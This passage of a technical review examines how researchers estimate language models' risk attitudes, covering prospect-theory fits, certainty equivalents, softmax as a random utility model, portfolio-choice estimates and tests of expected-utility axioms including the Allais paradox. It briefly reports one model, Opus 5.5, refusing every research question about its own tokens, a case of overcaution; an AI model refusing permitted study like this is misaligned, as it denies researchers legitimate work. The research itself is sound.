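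| Chooser | α | β | λ | Prize needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 1992 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 2.25 | $274 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.03 | $99 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.06 | 0.93 | 1.54 | $83 |
| Llama3-8B | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.52 | $40 |

Qwen's fitted value of gains grows faster than that of losses, so at $100 a prize smaller than the loss is enough to offset it, even though the model's λ of 1.54 looks like moderate loss aversion. Corazzini and colleagues take this λ to mean that a gain must be about 1.5 times the loss, which would be true if α and β were equal. Comparing λ between models without the other parameters is therefore unsafe.

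The Qwen estimate has other problems. Corazzini and colleagues describe seven stake sizes, each with four gain lotteries, four loss lotteries and one mixed lottery. That makes 63 lotteries, but they report 56, which is the total without the mixed lotteries that λ depends on. When they told the model that it was a man or a woman, λ fell to exactly 0.80 in both cases, with β at 0.60 and φ for losses at 0.70. Such round, identical values suggest that the search stopped at preset limits, so the estimates are weak evidence about either persona.

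Liu and colleagues' prompt left the models less freedom than Ross and colleagues' did. It stated the expected value and told the model to switch exactly once, which guarantees consistent answers even from a model that would otherwise have failed the competence test. The sure amounts on the list were also far apart. For a lottery with an expected value of $130, a risk-neutral chooser would accept $141.42 and reject $125.99, so its certainty equivalent could be anywhere in a range of about $15. Gaps that wide would hide small differences between personas.

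Later models also show little loss aversion. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) fitted prospect theory to nine models and found values of λ between 0.88 and 1.59. For GPT-5 nano, λ was between 1.005 and 1.04. Prospect theory described eight of the nine better than the alternatives did, partly because the models preferred a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value. Tak and colleagues found almost no loss aversion or probability weighting in Qwen3-4B when it reasoned before answering. But *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) reports that the theory did not fit every model tested, and that λ was above 1 for some models and below 1 for others.

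### Risk premiums in models of 2026

The most recent certainty equivalents come from Mikaelson and colleagues, who used a gamble that paid 20 tokens or nothing with equal chances. A risk-neutral model would have a certainty equivalent of about 9.5 tokens. GPT-4.1's was 7.57, GPT-5.1's was 9.29 and GPT-5.6's was 9.49. The values for the smaller versions changed less regularly across releases, but all were within half a token of risk neutrality by GPT-5.6.

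Better arithmetic does not seem to explain the wider trend. Mikaelson and colleagues had two other models classify 13,538 written answers in which older and newer models had chosen the option with the lower expected value. Most of the older models nearly always stated the expected value, and rarely got it wrong, but often chose based on the story in the question instead. GPT-4o stated it in only about half of these answers. Among answers that did follow expected value, the share that made no use of the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

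The same team ran a second experiment in dollars. Each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The table compares approximate risk premiums. A risk premium is the share of the expected value a model would give up for certainty. The token premiums are for gambles on the model's own behalf and are measured from the risk-neutral score of 9.5.

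| Model | Token gamble | $10 gamble | $10 million gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4% | 5% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −9% | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |

The four frontier models became more cautious as the stakes rose. Sonnet 5's premiums correspond to a γ of about 0.7 at $10 and 1.9 at $10 million, although the utility function behind γ assumes that γ is the same at every scale. The practical risk is that someone tests an agent with a small account, finds it close to risk neutral, and then gives it a large account.

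Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that these models may be reproducing human caution from their training data. If so, the models have picked up the response that Holt and Laury saw with real cash, since imaginary stakes had no significant effect on people. Alternatively, training models to be helpful and harmless may also make them more careful when the consequences look serious. Mikaelson and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ouyang, Yun and Zheng of how such training affects risk preferences for this explanation. We cannot tell from the price-list data which explanation is right.

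Some current models also depart from risk neutrality when the gamble is part of a realistic story. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash treated most stories as arithmetic problems but became strongly risk averse when investing a teachers' pension fund. Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in six of thirteen stories. In one of them, it chose to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review over a gamble that averaged 45. That choice would show extreme caution if the model wanted to make more such decisions, but it wrote that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. A certainty equivalent measures risk attitude only if the chooser wants more of what is on offer. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused every question about its own tokens, so it has no certainty equivalent for them.

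### Whether different instruments agree

Someone choosing a cautious model needs to know whether the same models are cautious on different tests. Mikaelson and colleagues found cases where they are not. Opus 5 was more cautious than Sonnet 5 with tokens but less cautious with dollars. GLM-5.2 was the most cautious model on a set of plain numerical gambles but was risk neutral when playing for its own tokens.

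The token and dollar experiments differed in wording, prize spread and currency, so some change is to be expected, but a single γ cannot account for the results of both. If Sonnet 5 had the γ of 0.7 that its $10 answers imply, its certainty equivalent for the token gamble would be about 2 tokens, but it was 9.5.

Questionnaire results can differ even more from lottery results. Wang, Li and Chen gave their six small models a 13-item questionnaire that financial planners use, and all six scored as average in risk tolerance, but fitting their lottery choices required utility functions of different shapes. One item offers a choice of $1,000 for certain, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. The last option has the highest expected value, $5,000, and earns the highest score for risk taking, so a model that always maximises expected value would look risk seeking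 on this item but risk neutral on a price list.

Liu and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement within one model. When asked directly to classify its personas, Llama3-8B labeled 94.5% of the women and 24.5% of the men risk averse. When it invested $10 as each persona, it put an average of $5.11 into shares for women and $6.33 for men. In the gambling game, α was almost the same for women (1.219) and men (1.218). Liu and colleagues suggest that the model could not maintain the persona in a more complex task. The stated expected value and the coarse list may also have contributed. The direct question could also have measured a stereotype about women investors that the list of numbers did not trigger.

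Results from portfolio questions also differ from the near-neutral results above, since all the models that Buchanan and Foster tested were risk averse. That may be because those models answered without reasoning, whereas most of the near-neutral results come from models that could calculate first. Mikaelson and colleagues come closest to a common scale. They report each switching point as a position between the gamble's worst and best outcomes and compare it with the same model's answers to a plain numerical gamble. Even on that scale, Opus 5 was the most cautious of the leading models mainly because of its answers to the realistic stories. A user who wants to know how an agent will invest would learn more from a few dozen investment questions at realistic stakes than from its rank on a general test of risk attitude.

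## Estimating risk aversion from answer probabilities

A model that chooses the safe option 51% of the time and one that chooses it 99% of the time may give the same answer when asked once. Buchanan and Foster therefore estimated risk aversion from answer probabilities. To test this method, they trained a model to have a risk attitude they had chosen, then checked whether the method could recover it.

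### Softmax as a random utility model

In a random utility model, each option has a score with a fixed part and a random part, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total:

Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ

In McFadden's version, each εᵢ is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, where the probability of a draw below x is exp(−e^(−x)). The number τ sets the size of the random part. Buchanan and Foster prove that if uᵢ is the logit of token i and τ is the temperature, this chooser picks each token with the same probability as softmax sampling.

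The proof is short for two options. A wins if ε_B is less than ε_A + (u_A − u_B)/τ. Write s for e^(−ε_A). For a given s, the chance that A wins is exp(−s × e^((u_B − u_A)/τ)). Since s has density e^(−s), averaging over all its possible values gives

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^((u_B − u_A)/τ))

This is the softmax formula for two tokens. Each further option adds another exponential term to the denominator.

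Economists who study people have to assume a distribution for the random part, but researchers who study a language model know the distribution because the sampling software produces it. In open-weight models, they can also read the fixed part. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) likewise treats variation in a model's answers as sampling noise, so it doesn't use the more complicated equations that economists need when people's tastes differ.

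In their conference slides *Do LLMs Have a Utility Function?*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) call the equivalence "not a metaphor". The equivalence is mathematically exact, but it applies to every token a model produces. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) uses the same theorem for ordinary text. If a model completes "The capital of France is", the formula gives "Paris" a high utility, yet nobody would call that a preference. A model that always favoured the label "A" would fit the formula equally well.

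The equivalence therefore can't show that a model has a risk attitude. A model has one only if its logits respond to return and risk in the same way across prompts, which we can establish only by experiment.

### The portfolio task

Each question offers two portfolios, described by an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the return varies. Returns range from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. Buchanan and Foster assume that a model values a portfolio at

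V = μ − βR, where R = σ² + μ²

R is the average of the squared return, so V is the expected utility of someone whose utility from a return of x percent is x − βx². A chooser cares only about the expected return if β is zero and is risk averse if β is positive.

β is not on the same scale as the risk-aversion coefficient γ. If the portfolio is all the chooser's wealth, γ is about 200 times β for returns near zero, so a β of 0.005 corresponds to a γ of about 1.

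Suppose portfolio A returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and B returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. R is 125 for A and 1,369 for B. B's return is 7 points higher and its R is 1,244 higher, so the two are equally good when β is 7/1244, or about 0.0056.

| Model | β | V of A | V of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 4.1 | 2.4 | A |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 4.5 | 6.5 | B |

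Two models from the same company would thus put a client's money in different portfolios. If B's standard deviation were 20%, as in the paper's sample question, the cutoff would be 0.017 and the estimates for all twelve models would imply choosing B. Models with very different risk attitudes can therefore give the same answer to a single question.

### Two estimators

To connect utility to the logits, Buchanan and Foster assume that a difference in V changes the log-odds by a constant factor κ:

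log-odds of A over B = κ × [(μ_A − μ_B) − β(R_A − R_B)]

For the seven open-weight models, they read the log-odds directly and average over both layouts to remove the position bias. They then run an ordinary regression of the log-odds on the differences in μ and R. The coefficient on μ is κ and the coefficient on R is −κβ, so β is the negative of the R coefficient divided by the μ coefficient.

Without noise, two questions would be enough to find κ and β. Suppose a model's log-odds of choosing B over A are 1.96 when B's standard deviation is 20% and 0.31 when it is 35%. The higher standard deviation adds 825 to B's R and lowers the log-odds by 1.65, or 0.002 per unit of R. In the first question, B's R is 419 higher than A's, which lowers the log-odds by 0.84, so B's 7 extra points of return must raise them by 2.80. κ is therefore 2.80/7, or 0.4, and β is 0.002/0.4, or 0.005.

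Buchanan and Foster could see only the answers of the five closed models, so they asked each of 400 questions 20 times in both layouts. They then estimated κ and β from the answer counts by maximum likelihood, along with a constant for the average advantage of label "A". Questions that a model always answers the same way add little to this estimate, and the most informative are those on which the model is nearly indifferent. Buchanan and Foster note that a second round concentrated on such questions would be more efficient, but they kept one set of questions for all the closed models so that the results would be comparable.

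As Bierlaire explains in *Derivation of the logit model*, we cannot use choices alone to separate the scale of utility from the coefficients it multiplies. This doesn't affect β, because the scale cancels when we divide one coefficient by the other. For a language model, we know the temperature, so we can also recover κ.

The formula for V looks crude beside the constant-relative-risk-aversion function, but it avoids a problem that Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) describe in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*. They consider a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 with a 10% chance and $1 otherwise. Putting the usual utility function into the logit formula gives these probabilities:

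| γ | Probability of gambling |
|---|---|
| 0 | 87% |
| 0.19 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 22% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 44% |

Above a γ of about 0.75, a more risk-averse chooser gambles more often. As γ rises, the two utilities shrink towards zero, so the difference between them disappears and the probability of gambling approaches one half. Someone who gambles a third of the time could therefore have a γ of about 0.3 or 2. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, reply that some of this criticism goes too far and that certain random utility models avoid the problem. Buchanan and Foster's V avoids it because V is linear in β, so a higher β always makes the portfolio with the larger R less likely to be chosen.

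### Results for twelve models

Several of the twelve models, including GPT-4o, date from 2024. The last column, calculated from β, gives the return that a portfolio with a standard deviation of 35% would need to be as good as portfolio A.

| Model | β | κ | Fit | Return needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.0031 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 8.6% |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.0033 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 8.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.004 | 0.39 | 0.63 | about 10% |
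| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.49 | 0.75 | about 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 1.04 | 0.89 | about 10% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 | 1.48 | 0.98 | 10.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.0048 | 0.16 | 0.94 | 10.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.005 | 0.28 | 0.43 | about 11% |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 0.38 | 0.82 | about 14% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.0079 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 18.0% |
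| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 24.1% |

Every model was risk averse. β varied almost fourfold across the models, and κ varied much more. β determines which option a model favours, and κ affects how consistently the model chooses it. In the worked example, Llama 3.1 8B's high β favours portfolio A, but its κ is so low that it would choose A only about 54% of the time, so a single decision delegated to it would be close to random. Gemma 4 would choose B about 89% of the time.

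For open models, the fit is R², the share of the variation in log-odds that the equation explains. For closed models, it is a pseudo-R², which measures how much the equation improves predictions of the sampled answers, so fit values are not directly comparable between the two groups. Claude 4.6 Sonnet's 0.43 is low even among the closed models, which means its β summarizes its choices less well than GPT-4o's β does. Its choices may be noisy, or it may weigh return and risk in a way that the equation doesn't capture, and the published figures don't show which.

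The high R² values for open models are also partly due to the choice of questions. Buchanan and Foster picked pairs of portfolios that would let them estimate κ and β as precisely as possible, which favours large contrasts. On randomly chosen pairs, β barely changed for most models, but R² fell to between 0.48 and 0.71. So the equation captures the main trade-off but leaves much of the variation on ordinary questions unexplained.

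### Six checks on the choices

Before interpreting β as a preference, Buchanan and Foster ran six checks, each with a score from 0 to 1.

- **Completeness**, here only a test of following the answer format, is the probability that the model answers with one of the offered labels. It was at least 0.90 for every model except Llama 3.1 70B.
- **Reflexivity** compares the probabilities of "A" and "B" when both labels describe the same portfolio. An even split scores 1.
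- **Monotonicity** requires a model to favour a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. All twelve models scored 1.000.
- **Continuity** takes a series of portfolios running from worse than a reference portfolio to better than it, and requires the log-odds to cross zero along the way. Again, every model scored 1.000.
- **Transitivity** looks for cycles among three portfolios. Eleven models scored at least 0.957. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857, meaning a cycle in about one in seven of the eligible triples, though some of these could come from sampling noise.
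- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives** requires the odds between two portfolios to stay the same when a third, worse than both, joins the menu.

The perfect scores are fairly easy to reach. A model scores 1 on monotonicity if it favours the better portfolio even slightly, and continuity requires only one crossing. But the scores do rule out a model whose answers don't depend on the numbers.

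The models satisfied reflexivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives much less well. The table's second column shows how often a model chose its favoured label when the portfolios were identical. The third shows the change in odds that the independence score implies. For example, a score of 0.5 implies a threefold change.

| Model | Favoured label, identical options | Change in odds from a third option |
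|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 58% | 1.2-fold |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 96% | 1.4-fold |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 100% | 1.5-fold |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 87% | 1.6-fold |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 99% | 2.1-fold |
| GPT-4o mini | over 99% | 2.4-fold |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 100% | 3.0-fold |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 96% | 3.0-fold |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 60% | 5.1-fold |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | over 99% | 5.2-fold |
| GPT-4o | over 99% | 5.6-fold |
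| Gemma 4 (31B) | 100% | 15-fold |

Buchanan and Foster argue that the label bias has no economic effect, since either answer to an identical pair gives the client the same portfolio. But their appendix shows that position also determined 14% of choices in which one portfolio had both a higher return and a higher risk, and these are the choices a client would delegate.

### Irrelevant alternatives

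Within a single prompt, softmax guarantees independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the ratio of P(A) to P(B) is e^((u_A − u_B)/τ), which doesn't include the logit of a third option, C. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) connects this property to the choice axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce. But adding a third portfolio changes the prompt, so the model computes new logits for A and B, and the ratio can change.

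A large change in odds can have little effect on choices. Tripling the odds in favour of A from 20 to 1 to 60 to 1 raises its share of choices only from 95% to 98%, while tripling them from even odds raises it from 50% to 75%. The problem is therefore most serious near indifference, where the choice depends most on the chooser's risk attitude.

The size of the change also depends on κ, so the scores are hard to compare between models. Gemma 4's logits respond strongly to everything, including the third option. Dividing the change in log-odds by κ converts it to an equivalent amount of expected return, roughly 2 percentage points for Gemma 4 and 4 points for Llama 3.1 8B. By that measure, Llama 3.1 8B is less stable than Gemma 4, even though it has the best score of the twelve models. The scores for the GPT and Claude models also include sampling error, because 50 answers per menu give only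 a rough estimate of the odds.

People break this rule too, sometimes for good reasons. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) recalls the standard example of a commuter who chooses between a car and a red bus. If a blue bus is added, it should take passengers mainly from the red bus, so the odds of car against red bus should rise. A change in the odds is harder to justify when the added option is a portfolio worse than both of the others, since it is a substitute for neither.

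Rajput and colleagues tested how three systems sorted short texts into categories. They measured how much adding a category changed the odds of the right label against its strongest rival. The odds typically changed by a factor of two to three when a small Qwen model had all the options in its prompt, and by 1.2 to 1.7 for a commercial decision service called Jev. They changed by no more than about 3% for a system that scored each option separately. Much of the instability seems to come from processing the options together.

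However, when Rajput and colleagues scored options separately by asking Jev a yes-or-no question about each category, the odds became stable but accuracy fell by 8.7 percentage points. A researcher could ask a model to rate each portfolio alone, but the ratings might not match its choices from a menu.

Surveys face the same difficulty. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a question about the importance of family. Removing the answer "not at all important", which a model hardly ever chose, could lower "very important" from 84% to 75% and raise "not very important" from 7% to 15%. Answer probabilities therefore depend on the options offered, so a risk estimate from pairs of portfolios may not predict choices from a list of ten funds.

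### Recovering a known preference

Nobody knows a model's true β, so an estimate of it normally can't be checked. Buchanan and Foster solved this by creating models with a known β. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B so that its log-odds on thousands of training questions would match those of a chooser whose β they had set. They then ran the estimator on questions the model had not seen in training.

| Target β | Estimated β | Standard error | R² |
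|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 | 0.999 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 | 0.994 |

This is good evidence for the estimator because label bias or the choice of questions could easily have made the estimates miss the targets. The paper says that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by its own standard errors they are about 4 and 3.5 standard errors from the estimates. The misses are tiny in practice, since they would change the return that B needs in the worked example by less than 0.1 percentage points.

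However, the test shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold. Buchanan and Foster trained the models on the same utility function that the estimator assumes, and in the same one-token format. The original Llama model may follow a different rule, in which case β would be only an approximation. A tougher test would be to train a model on a different utility function, such as one with loss aversion, and check whether the mismatch was detectable from the fit.

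Training had mixed effects on the model's other scores. Both versions split identical pairs almost evenly, as expected, because training penalised label bias directly. Training also penalised changes in odds, but the independence score rose only slightly for the low target, from 0.92 to 0.95, and fell to 0.80 for the high one. Transitivity fell from 0.99 to 0.96 for the high target, and continuity fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for the low one. Earlier versions trained without most of the penalties scored only 0.36 and 0.59 on independence. Their estimated β still matched the targets to four decimal places, so an accurate β does not guarantee that a model will ignore irrelevant options.

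Buchanan and Foster's result is promising for anyone who wants an agent with a particular risk attitude, but it is narrow. They did not test whether the trained attitude persists when the model reasons before answering or chooses between insurance policies. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, similarly fine-tuned models towards explicit utility functions in economic games.

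### Wording, reasoning and the assumed utility

The default estimates are much less reliable than the recovered targets. Buchanan and Foster repeated the experiment on the open models with a compact layout and with a neutral rewording. They also let four of the models explain their reasoning before choosing. The table gives β in each version.

| Model | Original | Compact | Neutral | With reasoning |
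|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0039 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 | – |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 | – |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 | – |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 | 0.0097 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 | 0.0065 |

All the estimates are positive, though one is close to zero, so the finding of risk aversion is fairly robust to the wording. But the ranking of the models changes with the wording. Ministral is the most risk-averse in the original wording, Gemma 2 in the compact one and Llama 3.1 8B in the neutral one. The fourfold range depends on Ministral's result in the original wording, and in the neutral wording the range is less than threefold. The published standard errors don't include this variation because they treat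 the wording as fixed.

Reasoning raised β for two models and lowered it for two, but it raised κ in all four. Their choices therefore became more decisive, but not consistently bolder or more cautious. These are small models, and their results are weak evidence of how a frontier model would invest after a long calculation. Buchanan and Foster present β as a model's default before it reasons about a choice.

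The results also come from a single kind of choice. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do LLMs Want?* that most models favoured equal splits when sharing money, but shifted towards keeping more for themselves when the social context was hidden. Portfolio choices may be similarly sensitive to context, and the three wordings vary the context only slightly.

The quadratic form gives implausible results at high values of β. The utility x − βx² reaches its maximum at a return of 1/(2β) and then falls, so with Ministral's original β, any return above 44% counts as worse than 44%. The riskiest portfolios in the experiment would exceed that in about a third of years if returns followed a bell curve. No sensible investor would prefer a lower return in those years, so this β can't literally describe how Ministral values money. Buchanan and Foster did not compare the quadratic form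 with other ways of weighing return against risk.

They also did not test the independence axiom, which concerns mixtures of lotteries and gives expected utility theory its particular form. A chooser that ranked portfolios by expected return minus a tenth of the standard deviation would pass the checks for monotonicity, transitivity and continuity, and the regression would give a positive β. But its choices would violate the independence axiom, so no utility function over money could explain them all.

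## Testing expected utility theory with pairs of lotteries

A single choice between two lotteries can rarely contradict expected utility theory. A risk-averse utility function explains why a model would take $3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of $4,000, and a less risk-averse one explains the opposite choice. The theory restricts combinations of choices, so experimenters test it with linked questions, where the answer to one limits which answers to another are consistent with the theory.

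### A test for each axiom

Tak and colleagues wrote questions of this kind for all four axioms. In their published examples, the model answers "A", "B" or "Indifferent".

The completeness test presented each question in both orders, for example $100 today against $105 tomorrow and the reverse. A model failed if it called the options incomparable or if its choice changed with the order, so the score partly measures position bias. It doesn't measure whether the preference makes sense. In one published answer, Qwen3-4B said it was indifferent between $20 and $30 because an AI cannot receive money. It would apparently pass if it repeated that answer in the other order.

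To test transitivity, they compared three options two at a time and counted the share of triples without a cycle. In one triple, the options were telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that leads to a death, and staying silent, which also leads to a death. Two of the eight possible sets of strict answers form a cycle, so a model that answered at random would still score 75%. Mazeika and colleagues tested the preferences of 23 models and found cycles in fewer than 1% of triples for the largest ones, far below chance.

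In the continuity test, the model chose between a certain $20 and a gamble that paid $30 or $10. The chance of $30 rose from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points, and the model passed if it switched between the two options only once. But a chooser who considers only the worst outcome violates continuity and would still pass, because they would take the $20 until the chance of $30 reached 100% and then switch. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that continuity conditions place no restrictions on choices from a finite set of options, so a longer list of questions would not help.

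Tak and colleagues tested independence by comparing a model's choice between two lotteries with its choice after both were mixed with a third. Their example offers a 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The first option has the same odds and a larger prize, so anyone who wants more money will choose it, even people who violate independence in other questions. Questions like this can detect confusion, but not the violations that made the axiom controversial.

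Models that reasoned before answering complied with the axioms more often than models that did not, across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues call it "fundamentally ungrounded" to use models without reasoning in economic settings. But the prompts for continuity and independence included an instruction to maximize monetary gain. On those two axioms, reasoning may help only because the model follows this instruction and does the arithmetic more reliably. Emotional prompts, and changes to a model's internal activity meant to induce emotion, modestly lowered the scores.

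### The common-ratio test

A harder test of independence uses two pairs of lotteries that Kahneman and Tversky made famous in 1979. These pairs are a simpler variant of Allais's original questions.

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | $3,000 for certain | 80% chance of $4,000 |
| Scaled-down pair | 25% chance of $3,000 | 20% chance of $4,000 |

The scaled-down pair divides both probabilities by four, which gives the common-ratio test its name. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports that in the original experiment, 80% of people took the sure $3,000, but 65% took the 20% chance of $4,000 in the scaled-down pair.

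Expected utility theory forbids this switch. If the utility of getting nothing is zero, a chooser prefers the sure sum when

u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000)

In the scaled-down pair, the same chooser prefers the safer option when

0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.2 × u(4,000)

This inequality is the first one divided by four, so either both hold or neither does. With the constant-relative-risk-aversion function, someone whose γ is above about 0.22 takes the safer option in both pairs, and someone with a lower γ takes the riskier option in both.

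The independence axiom leads to the same conclusion without any utility function. If a draw pays nothing 75% of the time and otherwise gives the chooser one of the options in the first pair, the sure $3,000 becomes a 25% chance of $3,000, and the 80% chance of $4,000 becomes a 20% chance. Both options share the 75% chance of nothing, so it should not affect which one the chooser prefers.

Economists also draw the argument inside a right-angled triangle, in which each point is a lottery over $0, $3,000 and $4,000. A point's distance from the left edge is the probability of $0, its height is the probability of $4,000, and the remaining probability is that of $3,000. The sure $3,000 is the bottom-left corner. The 80% chance of $4,000 is 0.2 to the right of that corner and 0.8 above it, so the line between them has a slope of 4. The 25% chance of $3,000 is on the bottom edge, 0.75 to the right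 of the corner. The 20% chance of $4,000 is 0.05 to the right of that point and 0.2 above it, so the line between these two also has a slope of 4.

Indifference curves in the triangle join lotteries that the chooser likes equally. Under expected utility theory they are straight and parallel, because a given increase in the chance of $0 always needs the same increase in the chance of $4,000 to make up for it. A risk-neutral chooser's curves have a slope of 3. The line joining the two lotteries in each pair has a slope of 4, so this chooser takes the riskier option both times. A chooser whose curves are steeper than 4 takes the safer option both times. Switching between the pairs, as most people do, requires curves that are steeper than 4 on the left of the triangle and flatter than 4 on the right, a pattern called fanning out.

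Prospect theory accounts for the switch through its probability weights. Under the 1992 human estimates, an 80% chance gets a weight of only 0.61, compared with 1 for certainty. A 20% chance gets 0.26 and a 25% chance gets 0.29, so the riskier option's weight is only about 10% lower in the second pair. Since $4,000 is worth about 1.29 times as much as $3,000 on the fitted value function, the theory predicts a preference for the sure sum in the first pair and the riskier option in the second.

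Other explanations keep the independence axiom. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) lets utility depend on what the rejected option would have paid. Getting nothing may feel worse after turning down a certain $3,000, and if that feeling is part of the outcome, the usual answers satisfy independence. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, recalls the philosopher Isaac Levi's proposal that the chooser cannot compare every pair of options. The switch shows that a chooser does not maximize expected utility over money, but it does not show which assumption has failed.

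### How noise imitates a violation

Suppose a model follows expected utility theory but its answers contain choice noise, and it takes the sure $3,000 80% of the time. In the scaled-down pair, the difference in expected utility is only a quarter as large, so noise of the same size decides more of the answers. If the noise swamps the difference completely, the model takes each option half the time. When the experimenter asks the two questions in separate sessions, the combinations are as follows:

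| | Takes 25% chance of $3,000 | Takes 20% chance of $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes sure $3,000 | 40% | 40% |
| Takes 80% chance of $4,000 | 10% | 10% |

In 40% of trials, the model shows the Allais pattern, choosing the sure $3,000 in the first pair and the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second. It makes the reverse switch in only 10% of trials. The model's underlying preference is the same in both pairs, even though this difference looks like a systematic violation of expected utility theory.

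Complete swamping is the extreme case. Under the logit formula, cutting the utility difference to a quarter also cuts the log-odds to a quarter, so a share of 80% falls to 59%. The model then shows the Allais pattern in 33% of trials and the reverse pattern in 12%, still a ratio of nearly three to one.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid doubt that this kind of noise describes people well. The noise adds a separate random amount to the value of each lottery, and the resulting rankings almost never satisfy independence. They prefer a model in which the utility function varies from one occasion to the next but the chooser always maximizes expected utility. Under that model, the safer option is chosen equally often in both pairs, apart from sampling error, so any larger difference is evidence against expected utility theory.

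The doubt matters less for a language model that answers with a single token, because the sampling software does add independent noise to each option's score. If the model's logits were proportional to expected utility, it would produce this false Allais pattern.

### Separating noise from violations

In 2024, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues proposed asking for valuations instead of choices. The chooser names the certainty equivalent of an 80% chance of $4,000, then the amount X that makes a 25% chance of X as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. Expected utility theory requires the two amounts to be equal. They found no systematic common-ratio effect in their experiments on people.

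Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that noise can distort valuations too. For example, a chooser with square-root utility should name $2,560 both times. The expected utility of the 80% gamble is 50.6. If noise adds or subtracts 3 with equal probability, the two valuations are the squares of 53.6 and 47.6, which average $2,569. In the scaled-down question, all the utilities are a quarter as large, so the same noise is equivalent to adding or subtracting 12. The valuations become the squares of 62.6 and 38.6, which average $2,704. This chooser appears to violate independence by $135 because squaring magnifies upward errors more than downward ones. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that, with enough risk aversion and the right noise, an expected utility maximizer could produce any pair of positive average valuations.

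Their remedy is to compare majorities. A chooser fails their "strong" test if it takes the safer option more than half the time in one pair and less than half in the other. Safer-option shares of 80% and 59% pass, while Kahneman and Tversky's 80% and 35% fail. The test is unbiased under many assumptions about noise, mainly because symmetric noise can move a share towards 50% but not past it.

The strong test finds fewer violations than comparing the two shares does, but still many. Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied it to 143 experiments from a 2023 survey by Blavatskyy and colleagues. Comparing the shares shows a common-ratio effect in 79% of the experiments, while the strong test finds that effect in 41% and the reverse effect in 7%. In the experiments by McGranaghan and colleagues, each effect appears in 10%.

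The results also depend heavily on the amounts offered. Echenique and Tserenjigmid tested a chooser who follows prospect theory on 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. Only 383, or 10.5%, produced the Allais pattern, and in all of those the sure sum was within 20% of the gamble's expected value. With randomly chosen lotteries, a chooser who violates independence would usually look consistent.

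Suitable amounts should be easier to find for a language model than for a group of people, who are indifferent at different sums, so that no single question suits them all. For one model, an experimenter can measure the certainty equivalent of the 80% gamble, offer slightly more than that as the sure sum, and then scale down the probabilities of both options by the same factor.

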